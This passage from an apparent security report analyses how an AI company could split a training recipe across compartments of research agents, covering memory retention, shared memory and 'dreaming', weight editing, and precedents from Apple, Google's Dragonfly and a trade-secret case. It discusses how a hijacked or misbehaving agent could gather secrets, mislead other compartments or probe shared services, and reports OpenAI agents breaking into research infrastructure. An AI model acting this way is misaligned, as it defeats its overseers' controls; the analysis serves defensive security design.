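The company can slow this down by deleting memory. The table shows the average share of compartments an instance holds, including the one it is working in:

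| Tasks completed | Keeps everything | Keeps only the last three tasks | Keeps only the current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| 6 | 67% | 42% | 17% |
| 12 | 89% | 42% | 17% |
| 24 | 99% | 42% | 17% |

Assigning each instance permanently to one compartment also keeps the share at 17%. It is the better choice for research because the instance can remember its earlier work, including what failed last week. But it works only if the instances have separate memories. If six instances stay in their own compartments but write to one shared memory, that memory will contain the whole recipe after each has finished one task.

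Deletion protects best against a thief who captures an instance once. A thief who controls the instance through twelve randomly assigned tasks still sees 89% of the compartments and can save the material elsewhere. Starting a new instance for each task makes control harder to keep, unless the thief's instructions are in notes that the new instance reads.

These figures assume that an instance remembers the technique from every compartment it visits. An instance that saves the technique only half the time holds 65% of the six techniques after twelve tasks. It still collects them all, but only after about 29 tasks on average.

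### What agents can remember now

Most agents with memory store it as text. Anthropic sells Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies. The service's memory feature entered public beta on April 23, 2026, according to the third-party guide *Claude Managed Agents*. In May, Anthropic added a research preview of "dreaming", which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memories for patterns.

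Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, called a dream, for cleaning up agents' memory. Agents write to a memory store as they work, and over many sessions it fills up with duplicates and contradictions. A dream reads the store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, out-of-date entries replaced and new insights added. The old store is left unchanged, so the customer can compare the two and discard the new one. According to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic debuts Dreams for Claude Managed Agents*, customers can also let the changes take effect automatically.

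Ordinary compaction shortens only one agent's conversation, keeping the most relevant parts. Dreaming can combine sessions and memory stores from several agents, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, and Anthropic promotes it as a way to find "patterns that a single agent can’t see on its own". If the company ran one dream over all six compartments, the dream would read the whole recipe, and the resulting store might contain a summary of it. Deleting a secret from the new store would not remove it from the old one.

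There is little public evidence on how much dreaming helps. Inventive HQ reports that Harvey, a legal AI company, saw task completion rise about sixfold in its own tests. A rate can rise sixfold only if it starts below 17%, so Harvey's agents were failing most tasks beforehand, and the result may be a poor guide to how much a capable research agent would gain.

Microsoft offers several kinds of memory through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Foundry now includes a ready-made knowledge graph, which maps how a company's documents and application data are related. In a feature still in preview, experts can rate and comment on records of agents' work, and their comments feed into later improvements. Customers can also use reinforcement learning to adapt some models to their own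 data, which puts information from that data into the models' weights.

### Learning that changes the weights

*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) defines continual learning broadly as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Here the term means, more narrowly, that a developer keeps updating a deployed model from its own experience, so that later instances inherit what earlier ones learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls the lack of this ability one of the biggest obstacles to truly general-purpose models.

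Some researchers are trying to have models change their own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint by researchers at six American universities. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace with no training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In the main set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

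This is still far from continual learning on the job. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication.

The methods are therefore at very different stages:

| Method | Where the information persists | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
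| Saved notes and memory stores | Text | Public beta at Anthropic since April |
| Dreaming | Text combined from many sessions | Research preview since May |
| Company knowledge graph | Linked documents and data | Available in Microsoft Foundry |
| Reinforcement learning on a company's data | Weights of an adapted model | Offered in Microsoft Foundry for some models |
| A model editing its own weights | Weights | Experimental, tested on maths |
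| Daily updates that merge what all copies learn | Weights of the main model | A forecast |

These are mostly products for customers, and an AI company may give its own research agents something different. But the notes, databases and logs that work today are enough to reassemble a divided recipe.

### The case for merging what agents learn

A company that keeps its agents' memories apart loses the ability to merge what they learn, which Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, considers one of the main advantages of AI workers. A person who spends a year on optimizers cannot transfer that experience to a colleague who works on data. If a thousand copies of a model each spent a day on a different problem and merged the results, every copy could start the next morning with a thousand days of experience.

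In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel argues that notes are a poor substitute for updating a model's weights, where many skills have to be stored. He imagines a series of students learning the saxophone. Each plays for one session and leaves written advice for the next, who has never played. No amount of advice would let the last student play well at the first attempt. Patel expects developers eventually to update their main model every day from millions of sessions, though he admits that merging separately updated copies may be harder than updating one.

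The argument is probably weaker for a training recipe than for playing the saxophone, because much of a recipe is explicit. A note can record the batch size, the optimizer's rule and the ideas that failed. It is harder to write down a feel for which experiment to try next or when a normal-looking loss curve is suspicious. If Patel is right about such skills, AI companies will have a strong reason to train on their agents' transcripts, which creates the form of memory that is hardest to inspect or undo. Daily updates would also leave very little time for RAND's review of what goes into the training data.

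A company could keep some of the benefit by training a separate copy of its model for each compartment. The copy that works on schedules would get better at them without learning the data filter. Separate copies cost more to run, because chips generate text efficiently only when many conversations use the same weights at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to run efficiently, and that a single user running a personal copy might use over 100 times as much computation as necessary.

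A large AI company might have enough agents to avoid this penalty. For example, if Anthropic divided its about 30,000 simultaneous agents among six compartments, each would have 5,000. If only a third of them were generating text at any moment while the rest waited for experiments, each compartment's copy of the model would have about 1,700 conversations, which is below Patel's figure but not disastrously so. The company might also be able to store what each compartment learns in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared model, which would largely avoid the penalty.

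The company would still lose anything its agents could learn only by comparing results across compartments. An agent that remembered both the architecture and learning-rate experiments might notice that new designs keep failing at the same learning rate. Agents with separate memories would record each failure accurately but would not see this pattern.

### Confining, deleting and reviewing memory

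Giving each compartment its own notes, database and logs is the most useful protection available, because it keeps the parts separate while letting agents build on earlier work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at level 4 that companies minimise or eliminate databases, file systems and services shared between sensitive compartments. From level 3, their monitoring system also raises an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one destination. A shared memory does this continually, so a company that kept one would have to exempt it from the alert.

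Separate memories don't protect a compartment's own technique. They make each compartment a better target, because its memory holds months of results and failed ideas that a single instance would never have seen.

Expiry dates limit how much a thief finds there. At level 4, RAND wants exports and working copies of secret data to become inaccessible automatically after a time limit or at the end of a project. The company can encrypt each copy with a separate key and destroy the key when the copy expires, which also makes any encrypted backups unreadable. Expiry is only a partial remedy if an agent still moves between compartments, because an agent that keeps its last three tasks holds material from 42% of the compartments on average.

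Deleting memory can also destroy information that the company will need. The American weapons agency struggled to make Fogbank again partly because it had kept few records. In AI research, an agent that has lost the record of a failed idea may use thousands of chip-hours retesting it. A sensible compromise would be to let instances' working copies expire quickly and keep one authoritative record in each compartment.

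Security logs are an awkward exception, because RAND recommends writing them to media that nobody can erase so that an intruder can't hide what happened. If those logs include the agents' full transcripts, they will preserve a copy of everything the company wanted to expire. It could instead keep a permanent record of only which instance opened which file and when, and store the transcripts in the compartment under a shorter time limit. Investigators would then have less evidence if an agent's misbehavior went unnoticed for months.

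Some knowledge has to cross between compartments, and the company can review individual notes before sharing them. Separate memories keep the workload manageable because most notes never leave their compartment. If 1,000 agents each saved five notes a day and 2% of the notes were useful elsewhere, reviewers would have 100 notes to read each day. At five minutes each, that would take about eight hours, or one person's workday. A dream that produces a new memory store for inspection would fit this process, provided it read only one compartment's sessions.

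Reviewing a change to a model's weights is much harder, because nobody can read weights the way they read a note. The Rio Times also describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. In a model with 1 billion weights, that would be 160,000 numbers, which is plenty to hold a two-sentence secret. The November preprint proposes that a person approve every model that an AI has made for itself. That person could test whether the model had become better at maths, but to check whether it had learned the secret schedule, they would have to know the schedule and ask about it.

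## How technology firms divide product development, and what it costs

A company can't delete an employee's memory as it can an AI agent's, so to divide a secret among employees it has to control what each of them learns. Apple has done this for decades. Google tried it on one politically sensitive project, the maker of Thomas' English Muffins does it with a recipe, and some AI developers now do it with their training methods. Most of the evidence on the drawbacks of this approach comes from former employees, unnamed sources and court filings written to win a case.

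### Apple's disclosure lists

In *Inside Apple* (2012), the journalist Adam Lashinsky writes that when Apple starts a secret project, carpenters put up new walls and frosted glass, and some employees' badges stop opening doors they used to open. Employees may discuss a secret only with colleagues who are "disclosed" on it, meaning the company has let them in on it. In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford University entrepreneurship programme, Lashinsky said it is hard to ask whether someone is disclosed on a topic without mentioning the topic. Agents wouldn't have this problem, since software could check both names against a list before delivering a message.

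At Apple, seniority doesn't guarantee access. Some employees can enter rooms that their own boss cannot, and managers withhold information from new team members until they trust them. Some people accept a job without knowing what it is. Jon Rubinstein, then a senior hardware executive, told Business Week in 2000 that the company had cells "like a terrorist organization." Only top executives see how the projects fit together.

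Apple justifies its secrecy mainly by the publicity it brings. According to a former marketing executive, Apple told new employees in a security briefing that a surprise launch brings press coverage worth millions of dollars. Lashinsky adds that early announcements give competitors time to respond and discourage people from buying the current model. But these secrets only have to last until launch day, after which anyone can buy the product and take it apart. A training recipe may need to stay secret for years while people and agents keep working on it, so Apple's successful surprise launches are weak evidence that the same rules would protect a recipe.

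The compartments may also help people concentrate. Someone who doesn't know what other teams are doing can't interfere with them and has little information to use in office politics. Groves said much the same about the Manhattan Project. Lashinsky also mentions that Apple sometimes keeps teams apart because they are unknowingly competing with each other. Apple then pays for some work twice, which can be worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will succeed, as long as someone sees both results.

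### Keeping hardware and software apart

Apple was especially secretive about the first iPhone. Scott Forstall, who led the software work, recruited engineers without telling them what they would be making, according to BGR's *How Apple's Obsession With Secrecy Hurts Its Software*. He testified at the 2012 patent trial between Apple and Samsung that his team had taken over a floor of an Apple building and locked it down with badge readers and cameras.

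Fred Vogelstein reported in Wired in 2008 that Apple had separated the iPhone's hardware engineers from its software engineers. The hardware engineers used circuits loaded with fake software, and the software engineers used circuit boards in wooden boxes. Only a few dozen senior people had seen the finished phone before Steve Jobs announced it in January 2007.

The fake software served roughly the same purpose as "optimizer K7" does for a data agent, letting people test their own part without seeing the other one. But a stand-in is only useful if it has the same requirements as the real thing. If the fake software had used much less memory than the real software, a phone could have passed its tests and failed later. So whoever wrote the fake software had to know a good deal about both the hardware and the real software.

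The iPhone was a great success, so this degree of separation evidently didn't prevent Apple from making a tightly integrated product, though it may have made the work slower or more expensive. Apple could also rely on the few people who saw everything to settle conflicts. In a divided AI company, that role creates the greatest exposure.

### Apple's results as a defence

Joel Podolny and Morten Hansen made the best-known case for Apple's structure in the Harvard Business Review in 2020. Most large companies have a division for each product line, with its own general manager. Apple instead groups people by expertise, such as hardware, software and design, with each group led by an expert, so no general manager runs the iPhone as a separate business. Podolny and Hansen argue that this leads to better technical decisions because the people making them understand the details. One of their examples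 is the iPhone's portrait mode, which blurs the background of a photograph and required dozens of specialist teams to work together.

Both worked for Apple University, Apple's internal management school, so they weren't independent. Apple's profits don't settle the question either, since a company can succeed despite a wasteful practice.

More importantly, they were defending cooperation between specialists. If dozens of teams had to agree on how a camera should work, they must have told each other a lot. This fits Lashinsky's account if Apple mostly keeps a project secret from people outside it and lets those inside talk. Dividing a training recipe requires withholding information between people working on different parts of the same product. The first iPhone is a better precedent for that than Apple's structure as a whole, but it is only one case.

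### Did secrecy hold back Apple's AI?

In October 2015 Bloomberg reported that secrecy was hurting Apple's work on AI. According to AppleInsider's summary, *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, Apple told members of its AI teams to lock their offices whenever they left and did not tell them what similar teams inside the company were doing. Apple had also published no AI research papers, while its rivals published regularly.

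Researchers outside Apple criticized its secrecy. *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (9to5Mac, 2015) quotes Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto calling the company "completely out of the loop." *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (pbokelly, 2015) quotes a passage of the Bloomberg article in which Yoshua Bengio said that really strong researchers didn't want to work in a closed environment. He said they wanted to know who their colleagues would be and whether they could remain part of the scientific community.

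These complaints are mostly about secrecy towards the outside world, which a company could keep up without any internal compartments. They also come from academics, who have their own reasons to favour publication. The claim that similar teams work unaware of each other is more relevant here, but its example was Apple Maps, whose launch in 2012 went so badly that Apple apologised. Poor map data or a rushed release could explain the failure just as well.

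Apple began publishing AI research in late 2016, which suggests that it took the recruiting problem seriously. It still fell behind Google and OpenAI, as Fortune noted in a report on a later shake-up of the Siri team. But OpenAI stayed near the front even after it stopped describing how it trained its main models, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, so secrecy towards outsiders cannot by itself explain why Apple fell behind. The effect of Apple's secrecy between its own teams is harder to judge, because no comparable company did the same research without it.

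### Dragonfly

Google has usually been much more open internally. According to a former employee writing in The Intercept (2018), most of its source code is available to all its engineers. Dragonfly, a planned search engine for China that would have censored subjects such as human rights and student protest, was an exception.

The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 workers knew about the project, called Dragonfly. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, was responsible for its privacy review. He said that Google kept the Dragonfly teams apart and discouraged them from communicating, even about technical issues, except through the team of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's operations in China. Zunger called this highly unusual, because even very confidential projects at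 Google normally had open communication within the project.

Zunger and other privacy and security staff wrote a report warning that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to take part in their surveillance system. Zunger had planned to present it to senior leaders, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. After several postponements, the meeting took place in June 2017 without Zunger or the security staff, because nobody had told them about it. Three other people who worked on the project supported his account of Beaumont's hostility to the review.

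The arrangement also gave Beaumont's team great control over what everyone else believed. Three sources said he told Dragonfly staff that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had met Chinese officials and said he wanted to return to the Chinese market. Staff had orders not to discuss the project with Brin, so they could not check. Brin later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly, and two sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented his position. Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment. A company that sends all messages between compartments through one coordinating agent has the same weakness, whether or not Beaumont misled anyone. That agent could give each compartment a false account of what the others had found, and none of them would have another way to find out.

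### A conflict that surfaced late

A second problem became known only after The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018. Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches typed into 265.com, a Chinese website that Google owned, to work out which results the new search engine would have to block. Google's rules required its privacy team to review any such use of people's searches. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the team learned what the engineers were doing only from news reports.

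After the team confronted the executives in charge, Google told the engineers to stop using the data. They switched to searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people in China look for. One source said that losing the original data had stopped progress, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other work.

This is a good example of a company discovering a conflict late. The engineers had built a prototype that relied on data they weren't allowed to use in this way, and a reviewer could have told them so at the start. But it isn't clear how much compartments contributed to the outcome, because by then Dragonfly also faced staff protests, criticism from human rights groups and pressure from American politicians, any of which might have ended it. Many of the people who described the project to reporters also opposed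 it.

Google disputed part of the story in a statement on November 29, 2018 (Google, 2018). It described Dragonfly as exploratory and said that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers. It also said that development had never reached the stage of a final privacy review. This is compatible with Zunger's account, since executives could have consulted some of these engineers and still kept them out of the important meetings. When The Intercept reported in December that work had effectively ended, a Google spokesperson declined to confirm or deny it, according to MeriTalk. In July 2019, a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019).

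The silos weren't complete, either. After the news broke, employees who had never worked on Dragonfly found pieces of it by searching Google's source code.

### Seven people who knew the whole recipe

Thomas' English Muffins bring in about $500 million a year, and customers buy them for their "nooks and crannies", the air pockets inside. The owner, Bimbo Bakeries, divides the secret of this texture into three parts: the recipe, the engineering and the process. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bimbo plays hardball* quotes a legal newspaper's report that most employees know only one part. Seven people knew all three. One of the seven, Chris Botticella, left in January 2010 to work for Hostess, a competitor.

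Botticella ran Bimbo's operations in California, including five factories, and had access to the code books, which held the formulas for every Bimbo product. According to Judge Greenberg's opinion for the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit in *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc. v. Botticella* (2010), Botticella accepted the new job on October 15, 2009, but did not tell Bimbo where he was going. He kept his full access for another 90 days, until January 13, and attended a confidential strategy meeting in December. He later agreed that Bimbo would have restricted his access had it known.

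On Botticella's last day at Bimbo, minutes after he told the company about his new job at Hostess, someone using his login opened twelve files in 13 seconds. Bimbo's computer expert thought this looked like copying but could not prove it. Botticella said he had copied files during his last weeks only to practise his computer skills, an explanation the trial judge found "not credible." The judge barred him from starting at Hostess until the trial, and the appeals court upheld the order. It held that Bimbo had to show only a substantial threat that he would misuse its secrets, not that he was certain to do so.

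The order against Botticella was preliminary, and neither court found that he had given Hostess anything. In *Defendant Chris Botticella's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, his lawyer argued that his contract let him work for a competitor as soon as he left, and that there was no evidence he would make English muffins at Hostess. Hostess had also made him sign a statement that it did not want Bimbo's secrets.

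Dividing the knowledge probably protected Bimbo well against most of its staff, because an employee who knew the recipe but not the process would have been much less useful to Hostess. It could not protect Bimbo against the seven people who knew all three parts, including Botticella, an executive whose job was to run factories in one state. Bimbo had acquired the Thomas' factories only in January 2009, so he had learned all three parts within a year.

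Compartments did help Bimbo in court, because Pennsylvania courts deciding whether something is a trade secret consider how widely employees know it and what the company has done to guard it. A developer that let every agent read its whole recipe might find it harder to claim later that it had protected the recipe properly. However, a court order is useful mainly against a person or company within the court's reach, and does little about a file that has already gone to a foreign laboratory.

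Botticella also said that when he saw confidential information after accepting the new job, he "blocked it" out of his head. Greenberg doubted this, remarking that "a human mind does not function like a computer."

### What AI developers have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar division in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said the company told people about a compute multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak all of the multipliers, though more could leak one. He compared this to the methods of intelligence agencies and resistance cells.

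This is a direct statement by the head of the company, so it is good evidence that Anthropic had such a policy in 2023. It doesn't show how well the policy worked or how many people were in each group. Anthropic had no large workforce of research agents then, and it does not seem to have said publicly whether the same limits apply to the roughly 30,000 agents it now runs at once. The security measures it announced in May 2025, such as requiring two people to authorise certain access and limiting how much data can leave its systems, were mainly meant to protect model weights.

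The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced a policy called "information tenting". Staff working on o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, had to check that colleagues were also on the project before discussing it in a shared office. One person told the newspaper that employees at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later made the limits narrower. The policy closely resembles Apple's disclosure system, which also made conversations between colleagues awkward. The details came largely from people close to the company, so they are weaker evidence than Amodei's statement.

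Both accounts are about human staff. OpenAI's changes in 2026, after its agents broke into its research infrastructure, seem to have been meant to contain the agents rather than to control which parts of a training recipe each one could read.

### Research on dividing work to keep secrets

In a 1997 article, "Keeping Organizational Secrets", Julia Liebeskind argued that companies can protect knowledge with rules about what employees may disclose, with pay that makes leaving expensive, and by isolating employees from one another. Because all of these are costly, and isolation is especially so when the work depends on people exchanging ideas, she argued that a company should use them only for knowledge valuable enough to justify the cost. The article relies on economic theory and examples, and doesn't measure what isolation costs.

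In Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection (2015), Carliss Baldwin and Joachim Henkel built a mathematical model of a company that depends on people who could use what they know to compete with it. The company can trust them, license the knowledge to them or pay them enough to stay loyal. Splitting the knowledge into modules changes how much a disloyal employee could gain.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each of $N$ employees could earn $v$ by taking what they know to a rival. If the company relies on pay alone to keep them, it has to offer each an extra $v$, or $Nv$ in total.

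| What each of five employees knows | Value to a rival | Cost of keeping all five loyal |
|---|---|---|
| The whole secret | $10 million | $50 million |
| One half, which has some value alone | $3 million | $15 million |
| One half, which is worthless alone | $0 | $0 |

The last row assumes that two employees with different halves don't leave together. Division saves the most money when each part is useless without the others. Such parts of a training recipe are also the hardest to improve in isolation, so separating the safest parts to separate may harm the company most.

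Botticella's case shows that people don't leave only for money. Hostess offered him a base salary of $200,000, $50,000 less than he earned at Bimbo, where he said he had grown unhappy during a painful effort to make the western factories profitable. An agent has no salary, so this part of the model applies to the people who control the agents, or to an outsider who must pay for each break-in.

### Which costs agents would inherit

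None of these cases measures how much internal division hurt product development. The experiments on teams of agents have more precise measurements, but most of those agents could read the same sources. The last column below is therefore a judgement.

| Cost | Evidence from companies | Would it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Apple's competing teams, and its AI teams that did not know about similar work | Yes, though software could detect some of it |
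| Late discovery of conflicts | Dragonfly's use of 265.com | Yes, and it might get worse |
| Checking who may know a secret | Meetings at Apple and OpenAI | Very little, because software can check a list |
| Trouble recruiting researchers | Comments by academics in 2015 | No, except for the people who supervise agents |
| Stress about saying too much | Former Apple employees' recollections | Probably not |
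| Use of secrecy to avoid objections | Zunger's account of Dragonfly | Only if the people in charge want to, or an agent learns to |

Duplicated work could waste a lot of computing time. Suppose that six compartments each run 100 tests a week, and that 10% of these repeat another compartment's test. If each test takes 288 chip-hours, as Hugging Face's standard test did, the 60 repeated tests waste 17,280 chip-hours a week. The assembly program could compare new jobs with old ones and return the earlier result. But an agent could then submit guesses to find out what the other compartments had tried, so the company would have to limit this service like any other channel between compartments.

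Late discovery might be a worse problem among agents than among people, because people often leak information that exposes a problem. Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from the press, an internal forum and code they weren't supposed to notice, and only then could the privacy team object. If an agent learned about a conflict in another compartment by a similar route, the company would have to treat it as a security failure. A company that effectively confines its agents therefore needs an approved way for them to report that something looks wrong, and someone who sees enough of the project to understand the report.
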